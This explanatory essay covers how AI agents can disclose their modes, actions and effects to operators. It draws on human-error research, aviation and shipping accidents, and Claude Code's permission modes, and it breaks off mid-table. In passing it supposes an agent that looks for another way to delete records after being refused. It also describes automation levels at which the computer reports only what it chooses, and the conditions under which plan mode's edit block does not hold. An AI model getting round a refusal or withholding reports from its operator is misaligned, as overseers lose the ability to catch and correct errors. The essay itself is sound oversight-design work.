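# What AI agents should tell their operators about modes, actions and effects

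## Why an operator needs feedback from an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal by using tools that change things, such as files, accounts or machines. A person has to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent edits the file, makes the payment or restarts the server itself. Its operator, the person who directs or supervises it during the work, learns what has happened only from the agent and its interface. Much of the research on how this goes wrong was done before AI agents existed, on cockpits, control rooms and early office computers.

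Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) give the standard definition, in which the person issues commands and receives information from time to time while the machine does the continuous work in between. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as ones with very high responsibility and very little to do.

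AI companies do not all use "operator" in this sense. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave reserves the word for companies and individuals that access Claude through a programming interface, usually to build a product. These operators often do not watch the conversation as it happens. The person typing is a "user", though a developer who builds an app and then uses it is both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses the terms "developers" and "users" instead. The older sense of "operator" is the useful one for questions about feedback because it refers to whoever is in a position to notice that something is wrong.

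A mode is a state of the agent or its interface that changes what the same instruction will cause, such as "plan only" or "apply edits without asking". An action is something the agent does with a tool, such as running a delete command. An effect is what the action changes in the world, and it may differ from what was intended. A delete command can run without error and remove nothing, or remove far more than anyone meant. Feedback is any information about modes, actions and effects that the operator could pick up, which loosely includes a line in a log that nobody opens. Disclosure is narrower. The agent or its interface must put a particular fact in front of the operator, in words or on a display, so the unopened log hardly qualifies.

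Suppose an operator tells an agent to delete the old test records, believing that the agent is connected to a test database. It is actually connected to the live database, which holds the records of real customers. The agent selects the old records by date alone, which would be enough in the test database because every record there is a test record. In the live database, the command runs without error and deletes old customer records.

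Feedback can help an operator catch both the agent's errors and their own. Developers' documents often address the agent's errors. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), for example, lists ways to limit the damage when the assistant gets something wrong, including controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. An operator can find such an error by comparing the result with the instruction. In the test-records case, this comparison reveals nothing, because the operator asked for the old records to be removed and they were. The operator has to compare the result with what they wanted, and for that they need to know which database the agent was working in, which the instruction didn't specify. A capable agent may well suspect a mismatch when it sees the words "test records" while working in a live database, but only the operator knows which database they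 had in mind. What follows is about the operator's own errors and what it takes to notice them in time.

### The gulf of evaluation

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) that people hold goals in their own terms, while a machine presents its state in physical terms. He named the two resulting gaps the gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation. A person crosses the first by turning a goal into commands the machine accepts, and the second by working out what state the system is in and whether it is the state they wanted.

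Norman breaks the cycle into seven stages. The person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. He offered this as an approximation and did not think the stages were cleanly separable; people skip some and repeat others.

An agent makes the gulf of execution much narrower, since the operator can write a sentence instead of a database query. It does much less to narrow the gulf of evaluation and may even widen it. Someone who deletes records by hand must first connect to a database and has a fair chance of seeing its name, but an operator who delegates the job may see only "Done, I removed the old records." The operator perceives the message, takes it to mean that the test database is clean, and finds that this matches the goal. If the agent cleaned a different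 database, the operator has completed all three stages of evaluation without difficulty and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Part of the difficulty is what Norman describes as the problem of level. In his example, a person dislikes the look of a letter, decides to change its indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, and so has to replace one formatting code with another in the source file. The replacement can succeed while the letter still looks bad. Each intention therefore needs its own check, and the person has to format and print the letter to check whether it looks better, which is the result that matters. The message "The delete command ran" tells the operator about the formatting code but not about whether that goal was met.

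Delayed feedback makes mistakes harder to correct. Norman's refrigerator had two temperature controls, which affected each other despite their separate labels, and a plate with instructions to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle. By then the owner no longer remembered the adjustment well enough to correct it. An agent that works for hours on a task creates a similar delay between instruction and result.

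Norman also explains why a false belief can persist. Users build their mental model of a system from what he calls the system image, which includes the displays, manuals, error messages and everything else they encounter, rather than directly from the designer. An operator who wrongly believes that an agent is connected to the test database will keep believing it until something in the system image contradicts it. Filling the screen with facts is a poor remedy, though. Norman notes that extra information meant to help with evaluation can distract people while they are forming their next intention.

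### Norman's argument about automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting published in 1990, argued that the machines worked well under normal conditions but gave the people in charge too little feedback to cope when conditions stopped being normal. He disagreed with the many people who had concluded that there was too much automation.

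He used an example from aviation. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and was badly damaged.

A fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA in 1987 ended better. The second officer remarked that he was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but the level in tank 3 was dropping. He did not know why. Because of that remark, the captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding it level without the crew noticing.

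Norman includes his other case because it involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had commented that the approach was too low, and the captain did not reply. The captain hardly ever replied, but this time he was incapacitated, possibly dead. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned incapacity during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

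He builds a thought experiment from these. One captain hands control to an autopilot, and another hands it to a first officer, who flies by hand. For either captain, the flying is now automatic. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would almost certainly say so, while the autopilot of the 1980s made the corrections without telling the captain.

The crews could technically have seen what the autopilot was doing, because it turned the same control wheels that the pilots use. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again overlooked the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. An operator can miss the name of a database in an agent's log in much the same way.

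Norman argued that designers leave such feedback out because the automation does not need it. Once the device performs its function, the task looks complete and informing the human seems secondary. He did not think alarms were a cure, because each instrument had its own single threshold and buzzer, and crews had to put up with many unreliable warnings. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, closer to the way a good crew talks, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it for the general case. He thought automation was stuck at an intermediate level, where it was powerful enough to take over the work but not intelligent enough to give this kind of feedback.

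That last part is now dated. Systems built on large pre-trained models can converse with operators in ordinary language, as Tsamados and colleagues point out, so an agent can at least make the sort of remark that the second officer made, but it may not do so truthfully or at the right moment.

The rest of the argument is plausible, but three incidents and a thought experiment cannot show that better feedback would have been enough. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an experiment in which an expert system automated a navigation task. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on. They concluded that the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from active to passive processing of information, and that the amount of control the operator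 kept made a large difference. Norman, writing later about automated cars, emphasized complacency. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it come to expect it to do its job. An agent's feedback therefore has to work for an operator who may be barely paying attention.

### A scale of automation that is partly a scale of reporting

Another classic source comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and their report contains a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still cite. In the wording that Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, it comes to this:

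| Level | What the computer does | What the human learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the human has fully worked out | Not specified |
| 2 | Helps by determining the options | The options |
| 3 | Helps with the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The options and the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not do | The selected action |
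| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The action, before it happens |
| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out unless the human stops it | The action, in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job | What it did, always |
| 8 | Does the whole job | What it did, only if the human asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job | Whatever the computer decides to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and, if so, does the whole of it | Something, if the computer decides that the human should know |

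The machine does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, and only the reporting changes. The human always gets a report at level 7, gets one on request at level 8, and gets what the computer chooses to give at level 9. Even at level 10, the computer may still report. A later, widely cited summary of the scale omits that possibility and describes the computer at the top level as acting autonomously, "ignoring the human".

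Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line of this kind makes it look as if more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Tsamados and colleagues add that there is no proper guidance for fitting the levels to different contexts. Both criticisms seem right for AI agents. An agent can do a whole job and still report fully on it, so designers can decide separately how much it does and how much it discloses.

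The scale also doesn't specify what a report should contain. At level 5, the agent in the test-records case might ask, "Shall I delete the old records?" The operator, who still believes this is the test database, would say yes. A level 7 report that the old records are gone would be just as reassuring. Neither message names the database, so neither would expose the operator's error.

### What the operator could learn, and when

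There are several moments at which that fact, or others that point to it, could reach the operator:

- While the operator is writing the instruction, the interface can show the mode, in this case that the agent is connected to the live database.
- Before deleting anything, the agent can give a preview, a statement of what the action will change: which database, how many records, a few examples of them, and whether anyone could restore them.
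- While the deletion runs, the operator can see how far it has got and whether anything looks odd, such as many more records than a test database would hold, and can have a way to stop it.
- When the agent has finished, it can report the effects: what is gone, from where, and how to get it back.
- If doubts arise later, the operator can read the agent's self-report, which is its own account of what it did and why, and check it against the action record, a log of tool calls and results that the surrounding software writes.

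The name of the database would help at each of these points, but less the later the operator sees it. An operator who notices it before the deletion only has to correct the instruction. Halfway through, some of the customer records are already gone, and afterwards recovering them depends on whether a backup exists. This is a reason to tell the operator early. It doesn't mean the agent should interrupt before every action, because people stop reading prompts that appear often and seldom matter.

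## How people notice their own errors

An operator who mistypes a folder name has made a slip, which is a right intention carried out wrongly. Having old records deleted from the wrong database is a mistake, because the action went as planned but the intention was wrong, usually because the person misread the situation. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason describes a slip as a deviation from the current intention and a mistake as a deviation from an appropriate route towards a goal.

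Reason's third category, lapses, covers failures of memory. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) illustrates all three with a coffee machine. Boiling the water before putting it in the machine is a mistake, because the plan is wrong. Pouring in milk instead of water is a slip, and forgetting to make the coffee is a lapse.

The test-records case does not fit neatly into this scheme. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, classed mode errors as slips, although he said that the person forms and carries out the intention properly and goes wrong only in classifying the situation. For the purpose of noticing the error, the case is a mistake, because what happened matched the instruction.

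### Why slips are easier to catch

Norman worked from roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He argued that people can detect an error only if they have some way to compare what happened with what they expected, and the two differ. A slip creates a difference because the act departs from the intention. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, so checking the act against it reveals no problem.

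Experiments mostly support this. Alexander (1998) summarises several in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*. In one, Allwood (1984) had sixteen people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their execution errors (roughly, slips) but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method (roughly, mistakes).

People spotted 64% of the execution errors in a sudden realisation, against 23% of the method errors. Suspicion after a strange result led them to another 22% of the execution errors and 26% of the method errors. So they caught a larger share of the execution errors because they recognised more of them directly, while about half of the method errors they caught came to light because a result looked odd.

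Rizzo and colleagues used a task closer to an operator's. Their sixteen participants searched a database, also thinking aloud, and noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. In one condition they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of the mistakes they made while working out something unfamiliar. In the other condition they missed 16% and 18%. The researchers thought that a demanding problem takes attention away from noticing slips. An operator who is thinking hard about what to ask for next may well miss a typing error.

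People can be very good at noticing their own errors in familiar work. *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf and colleagues, 1994) reports that computer users detected 96.5% of errors in a field study, though fewer in two laboratory experiments. Alexander's own study of aviation incident reports contained relatively few slips, which she took as a sign that pilots usually correct them before there is an incident to report. Air traffic control had to step in for most of the lapses and mistakes. Incident reports can't show how often pilots make each type of error, because an error that a pilot quietly corrects never reaches the database.

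### Sellen's diary study

Abigail Sellen studied diaries in which 75 people recorded their everyday errors and how they had detected them. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) analyses nearly 600 of these errors and describes three broad ways people notice them: from the action itself, from its outcome, or because something stops them. Alexander gives percentages from Sellen's 1990 account, which probably describes the same collection. Sellen treated lapses separately because people usually discover them when reminded of what they meant to do. The right-hand column gives the shares recalculated without lapses.

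| How the error came to light | Share of all errors | Share without lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The person noticed the outcome | 39.5% | 53% |
| Another person intervened | 15.6% | 21% |
| The person noticed the action itself | 11.2% | 15% |
| A constraint stopped the person | 7.6% | 10% |
| Lapses | 26.2% | |

People can sometimes notice an error from the action itself. Typists, for example, can often tell that they have hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. Operators who delegate to an agent lose most of this feedback, because the only action they perform themselves is writing the instruction, and they can't feel what the agent then does with its tools.

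People most often noticed errors from their outcomes, but Sellen listed several conditions for this. The person must have some expectation of the result, be able to observe it, monitor it closely enough, and connect what they see with what they expected. An operator with only a vague idea of how the database should look afterwards will struggle with the first condition, however good the report is. Remembering past errors can also help. Blavier and colleagues give the example of people who know they tend to write last year's date in January and so look for it. An operator who has once changed the wrong database has a similar reason to check the database's name.

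A constraint is something in the world that blocks the action, such as a lock that won't turn because the key is wrong. In the test-records case, the live database could refuse deletions from the agent's account. The refusal would protect the records and surprise the operator, who would expect a test database to allow the deletion. This depends on the agent reporting the refusal instead of looking for another way to delete the records.

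These percentages cover only errors that people noticed and recorded in a diary, so the study can't measure what share of errors people catch. It probably undercounts mistakes in particular, because a person can hold a false belief for years without meeting anything that contradicts it.

### A fresh pair of eyes

David Woods studied the same problem in control-room crews during simulated nuclear emergencies. According to Blavier and colleagues, his 1984 results showed that operators readily detected their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider to identify errors of diagnosis, in which the crew had misread what was wrong with the plant. *Behind Human Error* (1994), which Woods co-wrote, similarly reports that across several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, corrections to a wrong reading of the plant came mainly from other crew members who arrived with a fresh point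 of view.

Fixation may explain why a newcomer can notice an error that people already working on the problem miss. People who have settled on an explanation interpret new evidence in light of it and tend not to look for evidence against it, while a newcomer has no such expectation. Alexander describes a supertanker simulator study in which 36 marine engineer officers made 86 errors while handling faults. Officers sometimes missed an error because what they saw partly matched what they expected.

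Unlike the person who made the error, outsiders seem to detect mistakes more easily than slips. Blavier and colleagues cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues that found this pattern, particularly when the observers were experts. This is probably because recognising a slip requires knowing what the person intended, and usually only that person does. A mistake conflicts with the state of the world, which a knowledgeable bystander can see.

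When an operator works alone with an agent, the agent is the nearest thing to a second crew member. It can read the name of the database it is connected to, but if it accepts the operator's phrase "test records" as a description of the contents, it adopts the operator's false belief and no longer has a fresh view. A colleague or second agent who saw the connection and the pending command, but not the operator's description, would be better placed to ask why the operator was deleting customer records.

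Correcting the belief early matters because one misreading can produce many errors. *Behind Human Error* points out that people who misjudge a situation may omit the right actions and take others that would suit the situation they imagine. An operator who wrongly thinks this is the test database has no reason to make a backup, and may next ask the agent to clear out the old invoices too, because each new instruction will seem sensible.

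### Echoing an instruction and adding facts

Echoing an instruction back to the person who gave it is often enough to expose a slip. In one of Norman's examples, someone said "badminton" but meant table tennis. When the listener asked what they had said, the speaker repeated "badminton" without noticing the mistake. The speaker realised only when the listener said the word back as a question.

In another case, a driver never got that help. The driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked for the window to be adjusted. Each time the passenger asked what the driver wanted, the driver repeated the wrong request, and this went on for several frustrating rounds. According to Norman, the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, not whether it was the right word. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that an agent should repeat the specific detail back to the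 operator rather than just ask whether the operator is sure.

Suppose the operator means to delete a folder called "drafts-2024" but types "drafts-2025". The agent asks, "Delete the folder drafts-2025?" Seeing the name again gives the operator a chance to notice the mistake. The agent doesn't need to add any information, because the operator already knows which folder they meant.

The same kind of question doesn't help the operator notice the mistake about the database. "Delete the old test records?" repeats the operator's own words, so it matches their intention and they approve. It may even do harm, because the operator could take "test records" as the agent's confirmation that these are test records.

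A 1962 hospital study, which Alexander also summarises, shows how checking against a copy can go wrong. Barker had a confederate observe nine nurses giving medication. The confederate recorded 93 errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. This was partly because they worked from medication cards that nobody compared with the doctor's original orders, so a nurse could follow a wrong card exactly and not notice the error. Complications did little to reveal the errors either, because staff attributed them to the patient's illness or a reaction to the drug.

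Feedback can expose a mistake only if it contains a fact that the operator did not supply and that would probably have been different if the operator's belief had been true. If an operator wrongly believes they are working in a test database, it doesn't help for the agent to add that all the selected records are more than two years old, because that could be just as true of records in a test database. A count of 41,000 records helps if the operator knows that the test database holds a few hundred, but not if they have no idea of its size. A sample record with a real customer's name and address would puzzle most operators. The statement "This is the live customer database" directly contradicts the belief.

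The agent can't see what the operator believes, but it can start by reporting what it decided for itself where the instruction left something open. Here it decided which database to use, how old "old" was, and how to recognise a test record, which it did by date alone. The operator may have assumed something different about any of these. Stating them in a preview, before the deletion, gives the operator a chance to object even if the agent doesn't suspect a problem.

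Operators also need new information to notice lapses. If the operator forgot to switch the agent back to the test database after an earlier job, repeating the current instruction won't reveal the error, because no word in it is wrong. Norman notes that when a person forgets both an action and the intention behind it, little signals the error to them or to an onlooker. The agent can remind the operator by mentioning that it is still connected to the live database.

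### The chance of catching an error in time

Even the right fact can fail to help. Sellen's conditions for learning from an outcome suggest a simple chain, with one link added for whether the operator can still do anything about the error:

chance of catching an error in time = shown in time × noticed × understood as contrary to intention × still correctable

This is an illustration, not an established formula. Each link is a probability, given that the earlier links held. "Shown in time" is the chance that the screen shows a fact that could reveal the error while it can still be corrected. "Noticed" is the chance that the operator registers that fact, and "understood" is the chance that they realize it conflicts with what they wanted. "Still correctable" is the chance that they can still correct the error once they have understood.

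When an agent only repeats a mistaken instruction back to its operator, the operator has no chance of noticing the error from that message, even in large type, because the message shows nothing that could expose it.

Suppose instead that the agent names the live database in small print at the end of a preview. The top row of the table has invented numbers for this design, and multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 19%. The other rows cover different designs.

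| Design | Shown in time | Noticed | Understood | Still correctable | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in small print | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Small print, but never left out | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Name in a prominent place | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 39% |
| Never left out, but in a much longer preview | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14% |

Making sure that the name always appears raises the overall chance only from 19.4% to 21.6%, because most operators still overlook it. Doubling the chance that they notice it doubles the overall chance. Even if every other link were perfect, the small print would limit the overall chance to 30%, since a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. The last row is worse than the starting point because the designer has made sure the fact always appears by adding so much text that fewer people find it.

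Several respectable links can also make a poor chain. With each one at 0.8, the operator catches only 41% of errors.

The links fail for different reasons. Thimbleby and Cairns, in *Reducing number entry errors* (2010), point out that the more skilled users are, the less attention they pay to outcomes that should be routine. An experienced operator may therefore be less likely to notice the database name, though better at understanding what it implies. With the nurses' patients, the staff saw the complications but misunderstood them because they had another explanation ready.

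Whether a person can still correct an error depends partly on the system. *Behind Human Error* uses the term "recovery interval" for the period after an error when people can still reverse it or it has not yet done damage. If the agent waited only a few seconds before deleting, the last link in the top row might fall from 0.9 to 0.2, and the chance of catching the error would drop to about 4%. A deletion that the operator can undo for a week leaves much more time for the other links to hold. In *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, Reason argues that since nobody can guarantee to eliminate errors, we need better ways of limiting their consequences.

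An operator usually gets more than one chance to notice an error. If two messages each had an independent 19% chance of alerting the operator, at least one would succeed about 34% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an operator who skims past the database name in the preview, confident that it is the test database, will probably skim past it in the final report for the same reason. A second message is more likely to help if it presents the evidence differently, for example by showing a customer's name where the first showed the database name.

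## Showing which mode the agent is in

The operator who told the agent to delete the old test records made a mode error, which is an action that would have been right in the mode the operator believed was active but was wrong in the actual mode. Simple devices cause these errors too. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone presses the VCR button and starts a film. The phone rings and they press mute, but the sound carries on because mute is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The buttons look the same in every mode and there is no screen, so the person has to remember which device button they pressed last.

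### From word processors to autopilots

Someone who uses a remote control in the wrong mode finds out immediately and can press another button. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that highly automated systems had created new kinds of mode problem that older research on devices such as word processors didn't cover. They emphasised mode awareness, the operator's knowledge of the current mode and of what the system will do next in it. Most of their evidence came from airliners with computerised cockpits.

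The trouble starts with the number of modes, which designers add because each is useful in some situation. The flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff to landing, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots had to know how each one behaved, choose between them and keep track of which one was in use, often during the busiest parts of the flight.

The modes also affect one another, so the same input can do different things depending on the state of the rest of the system. Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. In the aircraft's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits in its program. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200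 feet of its previous target. By their account, the pilot did the third without realising how close the aircraft was to that target. The crew worked out what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Finally, the system changes mode without a command, for example when it reaches a target altitude or needs to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore make a mode error just by not stepping in after the change, whereas someone using a word processor has to type something to make one.

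Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots in a simulator, and only four handled the automation completely correctly during an aborted takeoff. Later in the session, the simulator cut the glideslope signal, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots looked directly at the display where the indications had disappeared and still took several minutes to notice, so removing an indication is evidently a poor way to announce a change.

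### Two accidents with the mode on display

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, another A320, was approaching Strasbourg. The captain had briefed a 3.3-degree descent. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, pilots used the same knob and small window to set the descent in two modes, and switched between them with a button. In one mode the number was an angle in degrees, and in the other it was a vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. The window would have shown "-3.3" for the intended angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

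The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. At 180 knots, which the crew had selected earlier in the approach, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 1,050 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain about 45 seconds after starting down, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The investigators considered a mode error highly probable but could not prove it, and they did not completely rule out a fault in the control unit.

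The active mode would have appeared near the number and again on each pilot's main flight display. The airline's manual also required the co-pilot to call out every mode change, though not the value selected for the descent, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). From the start of the descent towards Strasbourg, he missed six of these calls. When the captain began the final descent, the co-pilot was busy with the flaps, and for the rest of the flight both men concentrated on lining up with the runway. The two had never met before that day and barely spoke, so the display was only part of the problem. But the commission, in a passage that the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, thought the design of the controls could have contributed.

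The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket on 10 June 1995. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and doesn't account for sideways drift from wind or current. More than 30 hours later, the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

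According to the US accident investigators' report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997), the receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm, and then its screen, about three inches high, continuously showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for the lost satellite solution. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. All the watch officers said they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them.

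The officers were looking at other displays. The receiver sent the autopilot a code marking its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the false position. The radar map showed the ship on its planned track, and the officers' hourly checks used the same false position. The second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge had the correct position, but the officers treated it as a backup. The investigators blamed overreliance on automation, poor training, the second officer's failure to act on warning signs, and the design. In a letter of recommendations, the NTSB (1997) added that a console with several possible sources of position must clearly show which one is in use.

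Thirty years later, the Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) described another ship that ran aground in dead-reckoning mode. The officer on watch was looking only at the electronic chart and didn't notice the ship drifting off its route.

### A mode sign that nobody reads

Accident reports are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the flights on which a pilot read the sign and corrected the setting. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied ordinary monitoring more directly by tracking the eyes of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight that included difficult events involving the automation.

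The pilots watched basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than the indicators of how the automation was set up. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at an indicator without working out what it meant for the aircraft. So displaying the mode can fail at two links of the chain in the previous section, noticing and understanding.

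The study was small, covered one aircraft type and used a deliberately awkward scenario. But the participants were professionals with years of training on such displays, and there is little reason to expect a new user of a coding agent to read its status bar more carefully.

### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Asaf Degani's method can find some of these problems before anyone uses the system. The analyst writes down the machine's states and what moves it from one to another, then writes down what the user believes those states and changes to be. This second description is the user's model. The analyst runs both through the same events and looks for places where they no longer match. Degani developed the formal version with Michael Heymann in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The earlier paper by Andre and Degani uses a simpler check of whether the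 interface gives the user enough information to keep their model matched to the machine.

Their example comes from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 mph. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit, he lifted his foot and let the car slow down on a downhill ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and the car sped down the ramp into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

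| Event | Machine | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets the speed to 40 mph | Holds 40 mph | Cruise control is holding 40 mph |
| Driver presses the gas pedal and stays at 60 mph | Engaged, but overridden by the driver | At first the same; after ten miles, ordinary driving |
| Driver lifts his foot | Still engaged, waiting for the speed to fall to 40 mph | The car will keep slowing down |
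| Speed falls to 40 mph | Takes over and holds 40 mph | The car will keep slowing down |

The two columns already differed on the highway, but nothing revealed the difference until the last row. The car had no indicator to show that the cruise control was engaged, and its switches were in the same position whether the system was merely on, with no speed set, or engaged and waiting. Lifting the foot off the accelerator would let the car slow down if the system was merely on, but the car would eventually speed up if it was engaged.

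So even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted the outcome from what the car showed without also remembering having pressed the set button. Andre and Degani deliberately don't count on memory, so an interface passes their test only if a user can tell the state from the display. This is strict, since people remember some of what they did, but an expert on modes forgot within ten miles.

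The test is easy to apply to an agent. The agent fails if two states look the same to the operator but some instruction would have importantly different results in them. For example, it fails if the screen looks the same whether the agent is connected to the test database or the live one, and the operator can tell it to delete records. The test works best on the software around the agent, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It can't predict what a language model will do in a given state.

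### How to tell whether someone knows the mode

Researchers can't observe mode awareness directly. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, reviewed how studies of automated driving try to measure it and knew of no established standard. Some researchers watch how drivers react when the automation fails, or whether they take up other activities when they should be monitoring the road. Others track drivers' eyes or give them questionnaires. Definitions of mode awareness also vary. It is useful to distinguish knowing what each mode does from knowing which one is active, since a person can know what every mode does and still not know which one is on.

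Behaviour is an unreliable sign of whether someone knows which mode a system is in, though studies often treat it as one. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who texts while using a system that requires constant supervision. The driver may believe that the car is in a more automated mode, or may know that it isn't and want to answer their spouse anyway. A confused driver can also do the right thing by luck, or because the interface nudged them towards it. In the aborted takeoff that Sarter and Woods simulated, one of the four pilots who responded correctly said he was trying to follow standard procedure and hadn't understood what the automation was doing.

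A correct action may be only weak evidence that an operator knows which database an agent is connected to. Suppose that half of the operators know, and that 90% of those who know do the right thing on some task, as do 60% of those who don't. Of the operators who did the right thing, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, knew. Seeing the right action therefore raises the estimated probability that an operator knew from 50% to only 60%. If the task is to count the records, the right action is the same in both databases, so it provides no evidence that the operator knew.

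Each alternative has a weakness. People who have misread a situation are poor judges of how well they understood it, so self-ratings aren't much use alone. Researchers can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask what was going on, but the question may prompt people to think of something they would otherwise overlook. Researchers can also build in events that call for different actions in different modes, though this still relies on behaviour. Plum and Shi favour combining measures. With an AI agent, researchers could give operators a task in which the test and live databases call for different actions, record whether they looked at the database name, and ask afterwards what they expected to happen and why.

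### The modes of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The mode determines what the agent may do without asking, and the terminal shows the active mode in a status bar.

| Label in the status bar | What happens |
|---|---|
| manual mode on | The agent asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| accept edits on | The agent edits files in its working folder without asking, and can delete them too |
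| plan mode on | The agent investigates and proposes changes, but normally can't edit until the operator approves the plan |
| auto mode on | A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the operator |
| don't ask on | The software refuses anything that would need the operator's approval |
| bypass permissions on | Almost everything runs without a prompt |

Some of these labels are easy to misread. An operator might well take "don't ask on" to mean that the agent will go ahead without asking, when the software refuses the action. "Accept edits on" doesn't indicate that the agent may also delete files.

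All three developments that Sarter and Woods described in cockpits are present here. The modes have multiplied, and they interact. Pressing Shift+Tab in plan mode normally leaves the mode, but if the agent has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts work. Plan mode's block on edits also has an exception. If the operator started a terminal session with bypass permissions available, the software only instructs the agent not to make edits during planning, and any edit the agent attempts runs without a prompt. The documentation gives only one label for plan mode, so an operator can't tell from the label whether the block is in force, which fails Degani's test.

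Some mode changes happen without a command. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the operator starts getting prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. An operator who sees the prompt and concludes that the agent will now ask about everything is making much the same mistake as Degani on the exit ramp.

In recent versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the normal starting mode for terminal sessions. When it came out, developers had to enable it with a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Claude Code displays a notice about the new starting mode once, at the top of the first such session. After that, the status bar shows the mode. Confusingly, the settings files still use the name "default" for manual mode.

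Permission is only one of the things that change what an instruction will cause. The status-bar label doesn't cover the others:

| State | Why it matters | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Decides whether the agent asks first | The label in the status bar |
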